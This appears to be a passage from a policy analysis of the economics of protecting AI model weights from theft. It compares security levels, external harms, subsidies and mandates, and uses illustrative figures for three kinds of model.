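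AI developers resemble the airlines in some ways. They share suppliers, so a spy who gets into one company may find a way into another. A developer also gains less from protecting its weights if a thief can get an equivalent model from a rival. A modest subsidy or a law might be enough to bring every developer up to SL3, and perhaps SL4, if each would benefit once the others had done the same. But a modest subsidy will not work for SL5 if most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, because a company would then refuse to pay even if all its rivals had already paid. Reaching SL5 would still require a mandate or a subsidy close to 96 per cent.

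Protecting only one AI developer may just send a thief to another. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who chooses at random among identical houses but avoids any with a visible alarm. If a thief plans to rob one of three developers with equivalent models, each has a one-in-three chance of being the victim. Once one is clearly secure, the chance for each of the others rises to one in two. The protected company is better off, but the thief still gets a model. A subsidy for one company's security could therefore do the public no good unless that company's model were better or more dangerous than its rivals'.

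Varian also shows that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, works poorly in the weakest-link case. A company that expects full compensation from a careless partner has no reason to be careful itself. A negligence rule with a clear standard of care avoids this problem, which is another reason for a regulator to set the standard.

The economics of research is different. Varian uses the term "best shot" for cases where only the greatest effort matters, such as a city with several walls that is as safe as its highest one. Designing a tamper-resistant chip is close to this case, because nobody needs the second-best design. Requiring each company to develop its own would waste money. A government can instead fund one or two good projects and mandate the routine protection that every company needs.

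### Estimating harm that nobody has seen

The external harm is the hardest number to estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by December 2025. RAND does count one and arguably two leaks of a leading model's weights, from Meta and from the French company Mistral. These models were much weaker than today's, so the leaks provide little evidence of how much damage a theft would do now.

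Expert opinion is not much more precise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That seems too high for released American models, which open-weight models now follow by roughly four to eight months, but it might be right for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

RAND cites an estimate that NotPetya, a cyberattack that destroyed data at many organisations, caused more than $10 billion in damage. The $480 billion in the worked example is about 48 times that amount. That figure seems far too high for most stolen models, unless the theft also made a pandemic or a military defeat more likely.

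One way to estimate E is to list the main harms, multiply the cost of each by the probability that a theft would cause it, and leave out whatever would happen anyway. If thieves used a stolen model to carry out five extra attacks as damaging as NotPetya, and the theft raised the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 1 percentage point, the attacks would contribute $50 billion to E and the pandemic $100 billion. Two-thirds of E would then depend on the added chance of a pandemic, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If it were 0.1 percentage points instead, E would fall to $60 billion.

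Officials may find it easier to work backwards from the cost of each upgrade to the harm that would justify it. In the table of packages, moving from SL4 to SL5 costs $24 billion and cuts the chance of theft by six percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a theft would do more than $400 billion of harm. Moving from SL3 to SL4 is worthwhile above $100 billion. People who can't agree on E might still agree on whether it is above or below those thresholds.

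### What to ask about a model

The formula raises several questions about each model. The most obvious is what the model can do, since its abilities determine both L and E. Officials should judge the weights by the model's most dangerous ability, even if the developer's filters hide it from customers.

How much protection a dollar buys depends on the likely attacker. A few hundred million dollars might stop most criminals but do little to stop a leading intelligence service. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommended SL2 for a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, even though DeepMind thought such a model might interest "well-resourced state actors". SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic hackers. If DeepMind expected states to want the model, it should have chosen SL4 or explained why stopping them wasn't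 worth the cost.

E should count only the harm that a theft adds beyond what attackers could do with substitutes, such as open-weight models and distillation. Guarding copies of a published model has no value, so it is sometimes better to ask whether the weights should be secret at all. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares keeping weights closed with three ways of releasing them: with few restrictions, with safeguards, or after a period in which defenders have access first. Keeping them closed was best in 18 per cent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and one of the three kinds of release was best in the rest. Those percentages depend on which assumptions were included, so they are not the odds that release is right. But they show that a security budget can start from a mistaken decision to keep the model closed. The benefits of wide access affected the ranking at least as much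 as how quickly substitutes appeared.

A stolen model can do extra damage only until open-weight models catch up with it. Suppose they catch up six months after release, and a theft causes $80 billion of external harm in each remaining month. A theft at release would cause $480 billion of harm, and one at the end of the fourth month would cause $160 billion. A developer could therefore give a new model its strongest protection against theft and relax it later, which would free secure rooms and staff for the next model. It should not relax its defences against tampering, though.

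Officials deciding how much security is enough should also consider how much it delays AI development, but a company's loss from delay is not always a loss to society. If OpenAI slows down and its customers move to Google, OpenAI loses revenue while the customers lose very little. Officials should count as losses only the benefits that nobody receives or that everybody receives later, and weigh them against any risk that a slower pace avoids.

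DeepMind chose SL2 for models that are good at manipulating people, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This counted against measures "with substantial costs to innovation". That reasoning holds if people would notice the manipulation in time. SL2 is harder to justify for models that could help cause mass casualties, because DeepMind acknowledged that defences against some of those threats are hard to build and that a leak could be highly damaging.

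Lead time can matter more than all of these. RAND advises companies that need to move up several levels quickly to start the slowest measures of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

The value of keeping an option open can be estimated in the same way as the optimum. If the company in the worked example had not prepared, and could usefully spend only $3 billion on security when a dangerous model arrived, spending and expected harm would total $38.7 billion, compared with $21.9 billion at the optimum. Preparation is therefore worth up to $16.8 billion if the model is certain to arrive, and up to $4.2 billion if there is a one-in-four chance. Estimates like these would limit what a government should spend in advance on Nevo's research and prototypes.

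### Three kinds of model

The same S(z) can be used to compare three kinds of model. All the inputs are invented, so the comparison between columns matters more than the dollar amounts.

| | Released model near open-weight rivals | Unreleased model with dangerous abilities | Model that automates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's loss from theft | $20 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
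| External harm | $100 billion | $480 billion | $2 trillion |
| Share of external harm that would happen anyway | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Lost progress per dollar of security | $1 | $0.25 | $1 |
| Company's choice | $1.1 billion, 16% risk | $0.9 billion, 18% risk | $3 billion, 7% risk |
| Social optimum | $1.7 billion, 11% risk | $8.9 billion, 2.7% risk | $14.1 billion, 1.7% risk |

For a released model close in capability to open-weight rivals, the level of security the company would choose is close to optimal. A thief would gain a few months at most, and tight security would interfere with serving customers. SL3 seems about right. The company should pay for it, because the security mostly protects its own business, and a mandate could require SL3 of any developer that neglected even this. This group excludes Claude Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5, and any model the armed forces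 depend on.

**An unreleased model with dangerous abilities.** The gap between the optimal level of security and the level the company would choose is largest for this model, with the optimum almost ten times as high. The company earns nothing from customers on the model, so it has less to lose, while the public has much more to lose because nobody can download a substitute. Security is also cheaper, because the company can keep the weights on an isolated network and limit access to a small team.

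SL4 is a sensible minimum for such a model, and SL5 would be justified if the model could help kill large numbers of people. The cheapest option may be to stop using it. Gordon and Loeb give the example of information on a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly safe but unusable. A company with no immediate plans for a dangerous model could similarly keep one encrypted copy offline and delete the others. Since this is cheap, a mandate makes more sense than paying the company to guard a model it does not need.

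Leading states would probably make it a top priority to steal a model that automates AI research. They could use it to build successors that kept benefiting them after the stolen model was out of date. If their efforts made each dollar of security half as effective, the optimal spending in the table would rise from $14.1 billion to $19.6 billion, and a 2.4 per cent risk would remain.

DeepMind was right that the whole frontier AI field would have to adopt SL4 for such models, because one careless developer with an equivalent model would make the others' precautions nearly useless. But SL4 is designed to withstand states' standard operations, and states would target these models with their best ones, so SL5 fits the threat better, if it works.

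Developers will probably have such a model before SL5 is ready, and would then have to choose between using it at SL4 and waiting. This example uses the invented costs and risks from the table of packages, and the $1.7 trillion of harm to everyone that a theft of this model would add. SL5 would prevent $102 billion of expected harm for an extra $24 billion, so waiting would be worthwhile if the delay cost society less than $78 billion. The company would count only its own potential loss of $100 billion. SL5 would reduce its expected loss by $6 billion, which is less than the security would cost, so the company would go ahead at SL4 or below.
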